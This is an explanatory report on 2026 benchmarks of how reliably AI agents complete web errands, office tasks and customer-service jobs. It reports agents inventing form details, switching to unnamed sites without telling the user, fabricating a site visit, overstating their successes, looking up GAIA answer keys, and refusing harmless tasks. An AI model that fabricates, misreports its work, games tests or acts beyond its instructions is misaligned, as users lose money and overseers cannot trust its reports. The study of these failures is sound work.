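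Some runs that passed would have caused trouble outside a test. In a Make-A-Wish task, Sonnet 4.6 passed after inventing a phone number for Alex Green. Qwen 3.5 passed an insurance task by entering a New York ZIP code when the American quote site rejected Green's Toronto postcode. Zhang and colleagues present this as a skilful recovery, but a real customer would have received quotes for the wrong place and might not have noticed.

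The judge also made the opposite error. A DoorDash task asked for a 20-piece box of McNuggets, and Sonnet 4.6 put one in the basket. The judge marked this as a mistake because the person in the reference run had ordered two 10-piece boxes. The agent had declared both items correct but never produced a valid order, which was a better reason to fail the run.

### Why the runs failed

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs closely and gave some of them more than one cause.

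| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Defences against bots | 8 |
| Stopping before the final submission | 7 |
| Getting stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Choosing the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeating actions on a changing page | 3 |
| Inventing details for a form | 2 |

Defences against bots were the most common cause. Many sites show visitors a puzzle or watch how they behave, and block anything that looks automated. ClawBench's agents were easy to spot because they left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with around 200 for people, and never moved the mouse between clicks.

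When GLM-5 tried to apply for a flat on Zillow, it had to press and hold a button to confirm that it was human. The agent recognised the obstacle, failed to get past it, and then went to a different rental site, although the task named Zillow. Other agents made similar switches without reporting them, such as ordering through DoorDash instead of Uber Eats. A user might welcome an alternative if the agent asked first, but an agent that doesn't ask may open an account with a company the user has never heard of.

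Runs that stop just short of the end are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call this "last-mile hesitation" and found that six of the eight models often failed at the final confirmation. Some agents may have been cautious about spending someone's money, and in a supervised product, a pause at that point would be a sensible approval step. But the paper's main example looks more like an interrupted run than caution. Sonnet 4.6 had filled a basket with skincare products and was typing the street address when the recording ended, less than three minutes in.

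Wrong entries are more worrying than early stops, because an agent that gives up doesn't spend the user's money. Version 2 of ClawBench separates the two. It counts the runs that sent a matching final message, then uses a judge model to check whether the contents fulfilled the request. In the best result listed by NAIL-Group's *ClawBench* (2026), the agent sent such a message in 63 of 130 runs, but the contents were right in only 24. If the count is accurate, most of what this agent tried to submit was wrong. However, the count may overstate the danger, because some sites send a half-empty draft of the order that can be mistaken for the final one.

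Zhang and colleagues also say that agents refused harmless tasks for safety reasons, but they don't count the refusals. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and in a typical run it took four actions and loaded no web page. Such refusals could explain this, but the model may also have been unable to work with the software around it.

### How much of the failure belongs to the harness

All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that another harness might have produced different scores. The ranking gives some reason to think so, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about half as much as Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash sent OpenClaw a command in the wrong format and repeated the error for most of its 163 turns. A better harness might have corrected the command or ended the run.

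Evidence from other tests is stronger. On WebDS, GPT-4o completed 1.0% of tasks in a basic harness and 12.9% in Browser Use.

Han's experience with WebFovea shows how this can happen. He used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, and WebFovea came second in a contest based on WebRetriever. The software he started from used the wrong size for the screenshots given to the model, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the page. The model chose its targets well, but its clicks kept landing on empty space. On 24 practice tasks, correcting this and some smaller faults raised the number of successes from 8 to 20.

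Changes to the harness raised WebFovea's score from 31 to 57 out of 100 over four official submissions. Some of the gain may be luck, because live sites vary from day to day, and some came from speed, because the first submission ran out of time with 21 tasks unfinished. Even so, a gain this large without a new model means that a single score from one harness is a poor measure of what a model can do.

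Better feedback from the harness didn't always help. Han added a note that told the model when an action had changed nothing. On ten tasks where the model had been repeating itself, it acknowledged the notes but kept repeating itself, and it completed none of the tasks.

ClawBench probably understates what the same models could do in commercial products, which developers tune to their own models. Its browsers also started with no history or saved logins, whereas Claude in Chrome works in a browser where the user may already be signed in. This could avoid some login problems and perhaps make sites less likely to flag its activity as suspicious.

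Bot defences and logins account for 13 of the causes in the sample of 26 failed runs. If the sample is representative and every one of those runs would otherwise have succeeded, Sonnet 4.6 would have completed about two thirds of the tasks, which is a rough upper limit. That success rate would make it far more useful, but still not reliable enough to use a payment card unsupervised.

### No late-2026 scores for everyday write tasks

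The models in the original ClawBench results are several releases old. Version 2 has 130 newer tasks, but its listing of 11 May 2026 covers few of the leading models even of that time:

| Model | Harness | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Hermes | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hermes | 10.0% |
| Owl Alpha | Hermes | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Hermes | 1.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | OpenClaw | 0% |
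| Laguna M.1 | Hermes | 0% |

NAIL-Group promised results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. There appear to be no published ClawBench scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

The May results may not be reliable. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard lists the same top score, 24 tasks out of 130, for Owl Alpha in OpenClaw, so at least one of the two listings is wrong. GLM-5.1's zero in OpenClaw also seems more likely to come from a faulty set-up than from a collapse in ability. The older GLM-5 completed 24% of the original tasks in that harness, while GLM-5.1 didn't send a single final message.

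Current agents would almost certainly do better than those of early 2026. Anthropic's Fable model gained almost six points on the partial scores for OSWorld 2.1 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But better models don't remove bot defences, so we still don't know how often today's products complete ordinary purchases and bookings on live sites, which is what matters most to someone deciding whether to delegate those tasks.

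### Outdated answers and unreachable sites

A low score on live sites can also come from the test itself. Han developed WebFovea on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever and sorted them by the best result across all his runs. The counts are approximate, and a few tasks fit more than one row.

| Best outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 55 |
| Site unreachable from Han's network | 16 |
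| Reference answer outdated or based on another definition | 13 |
| Obstacle such as an image puzzle, or an answer spread over several pages | 6 |
| Agent unable to work a chart, frame or control | about 4 |
| Agent took a wrong path or made a wrong decision | 3 |

In the 13 tasks with faulty reference answers, an agent that read the page correctly would still have failed, because either the site had updated its data or the answer key used a different definition. One key, for example, gave the warming effect of a gas over a different number of years than the site did.

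Leaving out those tasks and the 16 unreachable sites raises the success rate from 55% to about 77%. That figure still overstates reliability, because a task counts as solved if any run solved it, much as in pass@k. It also covers only read tasks.

Of the two exclusions, only the unreachable sites matter to users, since a wrong answer key affects nobody outside the test. But a site may be unreachable because of where the agent connects from, and an agent on the user's own computer might get through.

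The contest also banned some methods that users might find useful. An early version of WebFovea could enter web addresses, and 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as querying a site's data directly or using a search engine. Han removed the feature to comply with the rules. A user who wants the inflation figure may not care how the agent found it, as long as the source is reliable.

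Other failures were clearly the agent's fault. After a puzzle blocked one site, an early version answered from memory instead of reporting that it couldn't reach the page. In another task, the model made up an entire visit, including the site's responses, and submitted an answer at the first step. In ordinary use, the user would see no sign of either failure.

### Repeatable or realistic

Copied sites are better for finding out why an agent fails, because a researcher can change one thing and keep everything else the same, as Elnaffar and Rashidi did with their two shops. Researchers can also easily repeat a task many times on a copy.

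Builders of copied websites remove much of what stops agents on live ones. *OSWorld 2.0* uses copies partly to avoid bot defences and changing layouts. A high score on copied sites means an agent can do the work once it has access, but users should expect it to succeed less often on live sites of similar difficulty.

Tests on live sites include those obstacles, but they make it harder to tell what caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues keep video, screenshots and network traffic so others can check a verdict after the site has changed. They also say the cost of live runs limited how often they could repeat a task.

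Hsu and colleagues offer WebDS on live websites and provide frozen copies of some of them. Running the same agent on the same tasks in both versions would give a direct estimate of how much the live web lowers the agent's performance, but their main results come only from the live version.

Even live tests leave out some of the hardest parts of an errand. ClawBench excludes tasks that require a government ID, a code sent to a phone, or a real payment that the researchers can't safely block. If the traveller's bank texts her a code before it releases the fare difference, neither kind of test has measured whether her assistant can finish the job.

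## Repeating the same task and changing small details

Tests on copied and live websites usually give an agent one attempt at each task, with one wording of the request. Someone who asks an agent to find a train every Monday also needs to know whether it will keep finding the right one, even if she words the request differently or the train company moves a button on its website. In 2026, three groups of researchers repeated tasks and changed details that shouldn't affect the result.

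### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In the broadest of these studies, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University devised measures for their four requirements (consistent behaviour, tolerance of small changes, predictable failure and limited damage). They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench ("tau-bench").

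GAIA tests read tasks, partly on the open web. Its questions have short factual answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, running code and reading attached files. One example in the paper is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The study used 165 tasks, the easiest taking one or two steps and the hardest six or more. An answer must match the reference exactly, apart from formatting. People typically get more than 90% right.

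τ-bench simulates customer service, and the Princeton group used its airline tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules, and changes bookings or pays refunds. A script then compares the airline's database with the correct final state. These are write tasks, but they involve no web pages because the agent calls the airline's tools directly. Its job is closer to that of the train company's own assistant than to that of the traveller's.

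Both benchmarks had faults. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues reported errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests. Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26, and agents were more accurate on those. The agents also looked better at judging their own work, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that correctly reports success seem overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve, perhaps because an agent can fail against a wrong key in the same way every time.

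Agents tested on GAIA could find the benchmark's answers. The study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that each task's folder held a file containing the correct answer, and that in many cases the agent went straight to a website hosting a copy of the benchmark. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version of the paper. An agent that looked up the answers would appear both accurate and consistent.

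### Repeats, rewordings and faults

For each model and benchmark, the researchers planned the following tests:

- The agent attempts each task five times with the same instruction. Where a model allows it, the researchers set its temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero.
- GPT-4o rewrites each instruction five times in the style of hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.
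- Tool calls run into simulated faults, such as time-outs and server errors, with a probability of 0.2.
- Data and tools change format, so that "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" or a field gets a slightly different name.
- After finishing, the agent rates its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o, as the judge model, reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules.

The faults were milder than the 0.2 rate suggests. In the paper's outline of the program, the software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a lasting error on about 2% of calls.

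The rewordings weren't always equivalent to the originals either. One version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and Paris, which saves the agent some of the work.

### How the measures work

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The study averages this over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, for consistency. With three successes it scores 0.04. It scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. An early version of the formula wrongly gave a zero to every task with mixed results, so agents looked less consistent than they were.

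This measure distinguishes the two agents described earlier, which both have a pass@1 of 80%. Agent B scores 1 because it always completes the same eight of ten tasks, while Agent A, which has an 80% chance of completing each task, would score about 0.49 on average over five runs. The researchers also measure whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and how much its use of time and computing varies between runs.

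Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

If rewording cuts an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to rewording is 0.90. The researchers cap the ratio at 1.

They measure stated confidence in two ways. Calibration is the match between confidence and results. To calculate it, they sort runs into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

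Suppose an agent attempts ten errands, reports 80% confidence in each, and completes eight. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 because it gives every errand the same confidence. The user has to check all ten to find the two failures. A second agent also completes eight errands, but reports 60% confidence in those and 50% in the two failures. Its calibration is only 0.58, but its discrimination is perfect. Once the user has learned which confidence level separates successes from failures, she needs to check only two errands.

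The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The study's version of the Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

### Small gains in two years

Over the study's 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

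The τ-bench figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, come from two pages of the dashboard, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
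| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 94.9% | 93.6% |

On this benchmark, reliability improved only somewhat less than accuracy, relative to the room each had to rise. GPT-5.5 eliminated about 48% of GPT-5.2's failures and about 41% of its shortfall from a perfect reliability score. The raw gains of 19 points in accuracy and 0.08 in reliability aren't directly comparable, because even weak models score around 0.7 for reliability, which leaves less room to rise.

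GPT-5.5's gain in consistency over GPT-5.2 is probably noise. The paper describes five runs per task, but the dashboard's figures match three runs per task. If there were three, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 of 78 runs and had mixed results on five tasks, while GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six. GPT-5.5 would then have completed 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, for a pass^3 of 69% or 73%.

Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of questions correctly, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. A score that low implies that it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for at least about two fifths of the tasks. Its resource use also varied widely across runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of about half the average.

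Better consistency is possible. The model with the highest overall reliability in Princeton University's *Benchmark* table for GAIA had an outcome consistency of 0.84 and an accuracy of 68.5%, so it had mixed results on at most a quarter of the tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more.

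In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, was still the only model on the dashboard newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The dashboard had no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so we don't know whether consistency has improved since the spring.

### Faults and rewordings

Agents handled technical faults well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the researchers injected errors, although the test was mild, which must have helped. Changes of format also did little harm. Rabanser and colleagues note that they didn't test larger changes, such as a new version of a tool.

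Rewording the tasks did more harm, with robustness scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. The model with the highest overall reliability scored only 0.77, so casual phrasing would reduce its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%.

Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when requests were reworded, but there even a slightly misread request leads to one of a few valid actions. On the web, an agent that misreads a request can run the wrong search, and each later step builds on that mistake. If the traveller types "later train thurs, in by 1", her assistant may search for trains that leave, rather than arrive, by one o'clock.

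### Confidence that doesn't help

Recent models are better calibrated, but not necessarily less confident. The paper describes all the models as severely overconfident on τ-bench. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 88% and 90%, respectively. Calibration would then have improved because accuracy rose while confidence stayed about the same.

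Recent models improved in discrimination on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate model on GAIA answered 79.2% of questions correctly but had the lowest discrimination of the 15 models, at 0.57. Its confidence would be almost no help to a user deciding which answers to check.

Even on τ-bench, keeping only the answers that a model was most sure of usually did no better than picking answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the only exceptions, and they did only modestly better. This weakens one argument for delegation, that an agent could do the easy errands alone and pass the doubtful ones to a person, because that requires the agent to be less sure about the errands it is more likely to get wrong.

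The study measured confidence only by asking the agent afterwards how confident it was. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because ordinary users can't inspect a model's internal workings. Other methods, such as having a second model review the run, might identify failures better, at extra cost.

### Wrong charges and refunds

For τ-bench, the judge model checked for changes the customer hadn't authorised, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and exceptions to the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and the researchers describe most violations as low or moderate in severity.

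GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in about one run in 16. The judge rated the severity of violations as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, so at least one must have been high. An airline with thousands of customers a day couldn't leave such an agent unsupervised. A traveller who delegates one booking a month might accept the risk if she sees the amount before she pays.

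### Is reliability just capability?

One objection to the project is that reliability is the same thing as capability. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it is correct when it reports certainty. On this view, if developers keep raising accuracy, reliability will improve too.

The dashboard's figures partly support this objection. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92 for the two benchmarks together and 0.76 for GAIA alone. Part of this correlation comes from how the score works. If a model's stated confidence always equals its true average success rate, it has perfect calibration but no useful discrimination, and its Brier score rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.91 at 90%.

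Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is close to perfect, which it isn't on realistic tasks. Below that level, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do. In the GAIA results, for example, two models with accuracies of 33.2% and 34.4% had reliability scores of 0.72 and 0.79. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than a model that scored 54.7%, but its outcome consistency was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.76.

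The reply is convincing for the separate measures, but less so for the overall score. On GAIA, one model with 25.7% accuracy and another with 76.2% both scored 0.82 for reliability. Hardly anyone would choose the first model, even if its failures were predictable. A person deciding what to delegate needs both accuracy and consistency, and pass^k measures them together.

The study's two benchmarks cover little of what people ask assistants to do, and neither includes buying something on a live site. Its safety results also depend on GPT-4o, an old model that makes mistakes of its own.

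The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the choice of harness can change scores considerably. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it with the same Princeton group's own harness, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Commercial assistants could likewise be more or less consistent than the same models were in this study.

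### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of inconsistency on OSWorld's virtual desktop. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42% of tasks.

Failures were still concentrated in certain tasks. Over three runs, the GPT-5 agent had a pass@1 of 57.6% and a pass^3 of 45.4%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^3 would have been only 19%. As with Agent B, users can learn to avoid some of the tasks it tends to fail.

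The researchers tested three possible sources of variation: randomness in the model or its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. For each change, they compared results task by task, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others in an average.

Their main comparison was McNemar's test. It uses b, the number of tasks that an agent newly completes in all three runs, and c, the number that it no longer does. The net change is b − c, and the test statistic is

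χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If a change made 60 tasks fully reliable and 12 tasks unreliable, the net gain would be 48 tasks and χ² would be 32, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also counts partial gains, such as a task that goes from one success in three attempts to two.

The table shows pass^3 for three agents, with the net change in fully reliable tasks in brackets. Changes of 20 or more tasks were statistically significant in McNemar's test, and the smaller ones weren't.

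| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% (−10) | 55.7% (−20) | 35.5% (−1) |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% (+48) | 67.3% (+22) | 38.2% (+9) |
| Retries after a bare report of failure | 55.7% (+41) | 66.8% (+20) | 49.6% (+50) |
| Retries after an explanation | 63.2% (+68) | 70.6% (+34) | 63.4% (+100) |

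Removing randomness made two of the three smaller open models the researchers tested more reliable and the third less reliable. The number of fully reliable tasks rose by 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell by 20 for a Qwen model. Without randomness, a model may repeat the same bad choice every time. Changing the desktop's appearance but not the task made Claude Sonnet 4.6 significantly less reliable.

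Clearer instructions helped more. But the researchers used the grading scripts to write the clearer versions, so part of the gain came from fixing faulty tasks, such as the car rental task that didn't mention the noon pick-up. The rest of the gain should carry over to ordinary use, so the traveller should get better results if she says that arriving by one o'clock matters more than the fare.

To test changes of plan, the researchers compared an agent's earlier runs, extracted a plan from what had worked, and gave the agent that plan for its next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5 had gained 27 fully reliable tasks on top of the gains from clearer instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 15 after the first round and was still four below its starting point after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans drew on incomplete feedback because it often works through code, whose effects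 their software struggled to detect. Even the successful plans depended on knowing which earlier runs had really succeeded, which a user doesn't always know.

### When the website misbehaves

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on changes to the website itself. It uses ten copied sites, including a shop, a mailbox and a restaurant booking service, with 149 tasks. Eight models attempted every task on a clean version of the site and on six altered versions. The scores give partial credit for checkpoints reached within each task.

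| Version of the site | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 54% |
| Hidden or decoy elements in the page's code | 50% |
| 35% of actions fail at random | 46% |
| Text and buttons resized, rotated or moved | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint on all seven versions, usually in seven to ten steps.

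Requiring a double click caused the largest drops, but it is the least realistic change, since few websites require one. Pop-ups are common, however, and they alone cut the average score by about a fifth. The models tested are also old, and the newest include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even on the clean sites, agents took about 62 steps per task where people needed seven, which suggests that the harness made the tasks harder for them. The comparison between versions is more informative than the scores because only the site changed. Bai and colleagues changed one thing at a time, whereas a real site can show a pop-up and fail to register a click on the same page.

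Many agents repeated an action that had done nothing. On the clean sites, 58% of runs contained at least two identical actions in a row. This rose to 83% where clicks failed at random, but a second click is a sensible response there. Repeating was less sensible on the double-click sites, where about 96% of runs contained repeats and one agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. Repeats were almost as common when the page included the rule as when it didn't. These loops mostly waste the user's time and money, but the harness can easily detect them.

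Failures are harder to catch when the agent reports success. An agent could end a run by reporting success or failure, and otherwise the run stopped at 100 steps. Bai and colleagues compared the number of tasks that agents claimed to have completed with the number they actually completed. The claims were too high even on the clean sites. On the double-click sites they reached 5.3 times the true number, so at most 19% of the reported successes were real.

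When the page didn't mention the rule, a single click only selected an item, and the next screenshot would have shown the agent that the expected page hadn't opened. Agents that still reported success either missed this or ignored it, so asking the same agent whether it has finished is a weak safeguard. The researchers' scripts detected the failures by inspecting the website itself. The traveller can do something similar by opening her booking, or waiting for the train company's confirmation email, before she lets the assistant write to Priya.

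## Simulated workdays: mail, files and colleagues

The last step of the traveller's errand is an email to Priya. To write it, the assistant has to find the right Priya, decide whether the new ticket is certain enough to mention, and leave out everything else in the mailbox. Two benchmarks from November 2026 test this kind of work. ShellBench gives an agent a user's cluttered files, and CoworkerBench gives it a job in an office where simulated colleagues write back.

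### A hundred requests and a lot of clutter

To build *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started from more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share for research. They grouped similar requests, and a language model wrote a short scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers turned such scenarios into 100 tasks, and four other people reviewed each task.

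A typical task gives the agent a 43-word request and a folder of 188 files, including emails, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. Some files are out of date, some contradict each other, and a few are phishing emails. The agent uses typed commands and simulated applications, so it never has to find a button on a page.

Ten tasks have scripted tests. For each of the other 90, a judge model checks 5 to 13 criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Errors therefore compound, much as they do over the steps of a long errand. An agent that met each of eight criteria 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 66% of tasks.

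*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports November results from 53,100 runs across 12 models and five harnesses. A December edition raises this to 84,600 runs and 19 models. GPT-6 Astra leads in both. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, and it passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol were about one percentage point behind on single attempts.

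Settings mattered more than the choice among those three. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.4% of attempts in the Claude Code harness and 65.3% in the Pi harness. GPT-6.2 Astra, added in December, passed 50.5% at its lowest reasoning effort and 66.4% at its highest. Users of commercial assistants often don't know which harness or effort setting they are getting.

The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit that makes one of the five harnesses, ran the study with several partners, including Parsewave, which builds training tasks for AI laboratories. OpenClaw's harness came third, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the runs, including its own.

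### One dinner, nine criteria

In one task that Koc and colleagues print nearly in full, Zainab wants a restaurant for herself and three friends that evening. She asks for a short note that recommends one place, rules out the near-misses and names "the exact files you used" to settle the budget and timing.

Her folder holds 180 files. A saved web page shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon announces a private party there. The free table at Baan Thai is at a different branch. One friend can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. Kesar Kitchen has a confirmed booking that allows for both, and a voucher keeps it close to what the group usually spends. Four of the nine criteria concern correctness and five concern safety. One of the safety criteria forbids the agent to repeat a friend's private family note.

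| Result | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 531 | 846 |
| Chose the right restaurant | 522 | 828 |
| Met all nine criteria | 152 | 220 |
| Failed only on naming the files | 331 | 518 |

Nearly all the runs would have given Zainab a good dinner, and 91% of the November runs and 87% of the December runs would have passed if naming the files hadn't counted.

Still, she did ask for the files, and their names let her open the booking and the calendar and confirm the recommendation in a minute, instead of trusting the note or searching 180 files herself. This hardly matters for a dinner, but it would matter if a folder held two versions of the same invoice and she needed to know, before paying, which one the agent had read.

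The criterion is also stricter than her request. It requires the note to name five records: the group chat, the calendar, past receipts, the booking and the voucher list. An agent that settled the question using only four of them, and accurately named those four, would fail.

Runs that chose the right restaurant but broke at least one other criterion are a smaller group of failures, but they deserve more attention. There were 39 in November and 90 in December. The other criteria cover the allergies, the budget and the private note, but a run could also fail by leaving out a near-miss.

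Similar requirements to name sources appear in 77 of the 90 judged tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% probably understates how often it got the substance right. However, there is no overall count of runs that failed only because they didn't name sources.

### Failures cluster in particular tasks

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks and in at least one on 75.1%. If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, those figures would be 24% (0.625³) and 95% (1 − 0.375³). Its successes and failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. Differences between harnesses explain almost none of this. If all tasks were equally hard and only the harness mattered, the figure for three successes would rise from 24% to 25%.

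Results cluster by task, so one trial is a good guide to how another will go. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three trials on 48.8% of tasks, in none on 24.9%, and in one or two on the remaining 26.3%. Its 62.5% average implies that it succeeded twice on about 14.8% of tasks and once on about 11.5%. Two attempts at the same task would then both succeed 53.7% of the time (48.8 plus a third of 14.8). Dividing by 62.5 gives an 86% chance that the agent succeeds again after one success. The same reasoning gives a 23% chance that it succeeds after one failure.

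A user with a recurring job could benefit from this by checking the first few results closely before deciding whether to keep delegating it. But she has to be able to recognise a failure, and next month's files will be different. For a one-off errand she has no earlier results to go on, and the agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute, as Rabanser and colleagues found. Some of the mixed results may also come from the judge model, which graded each run only once.

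### Correct work with an unsafe part

More than half of ShellBench's criteria, 381 of 721, concern safety. In the December edition, 17.1% of all runs failed at least one safety criterion. Of the 40,871 runs that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) still failed on safety. In those runs, the user would have received work that answered her request correctly but contained something it shouldn't have or lacked a precaution it needed.

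| Model | All runs that failed on safety | Otherwise correct runs that failed on safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.1% | 23.0% |

"Safety" covers a wide range of failures here. In a task about freight charges, 340 of 846 runs broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or an early release of June's charges. In another, 130 runs left passwords, working share links or other private details in files meant for outsiders. But the criterion that agents failed most often, 646 times out of 846, required a plan for the day to cover a child's pick-up from school, and an agent could fail it by not mentioning the pick-up. Koc and colleagues did not grade how much harm each failure would do.

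The judge model also made mistakes. Human annotators, who hadn't seen its verdicts, agreed with 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 safety fails. Wrong fails raise the reported failure rate, but the judge passed far more safety criteria than it failed, so even 3 wrong passes in 84 could mean that it missed as many failures as it wrongly reported. With only 17 fails in the sample, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

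Agents do much better in a simpler simulated office. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reran a 2024 benchmark of 690 workplace requests. A program grades each task by comparing five databases with their expected state. Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of the tasks and took an unintended harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9%. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% and took such actions in 26%, though on an earlier version of the test that still had some faults.

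Better models therefore also seem safer on WorkBench and, to some extent, on ShellBench. Neither test includes another person who wants something from the agent.

### A day among colleagues

Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), most of them at the data company Mercor, designed *CoworkerBench* to have tasks that are easy in themselves but hard because of the people around them. They distinguish technical difficulty, which remains when the agent has everything it needs and can work alone, from organisational difficulty, which comes from other people's decisions, secrets and interests. For example, updating a schedule is technically easy, but the organisational difficulty is knowing who must approve the update and who may hear about it before it is approved.

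A run simulates one working day:

1. The agent learns its position, name and address, and receives a folder with the material that a new employee would get.
2. Work reaches it through copies of mail, chat and calendar programs. Some is already waiting in the inbox, and some arrives later.
3. Each turn the agent takes costs 30 simulated seconds, so it can miss a deadline by waiting too long.
4. Colleagues, played by another language model, answer when the agent's actions reach them or when a script calls on them. They have their own goals and authority, and may press the agent or refuse to help.
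5. Afterwards, a judge model applies a list of checks. The agent passes only if it meets every one.

The 100 tasks cover 60 occupations and include 482 colleagues and 566 checks. Each check cites the part of the agent's material where it could have learned what people expected. If a scripted event doesn't happen as written, the researchers discard the run. Eleven models attempted every task three times, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

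The table gives results at each model's highest effort. The last column is the cube of the single-run success rate, which is how often the agent would succeed three times in a row if every task were equally hard.

| Model | Single run | At least once in three | Every time | Every time, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 18.8% |
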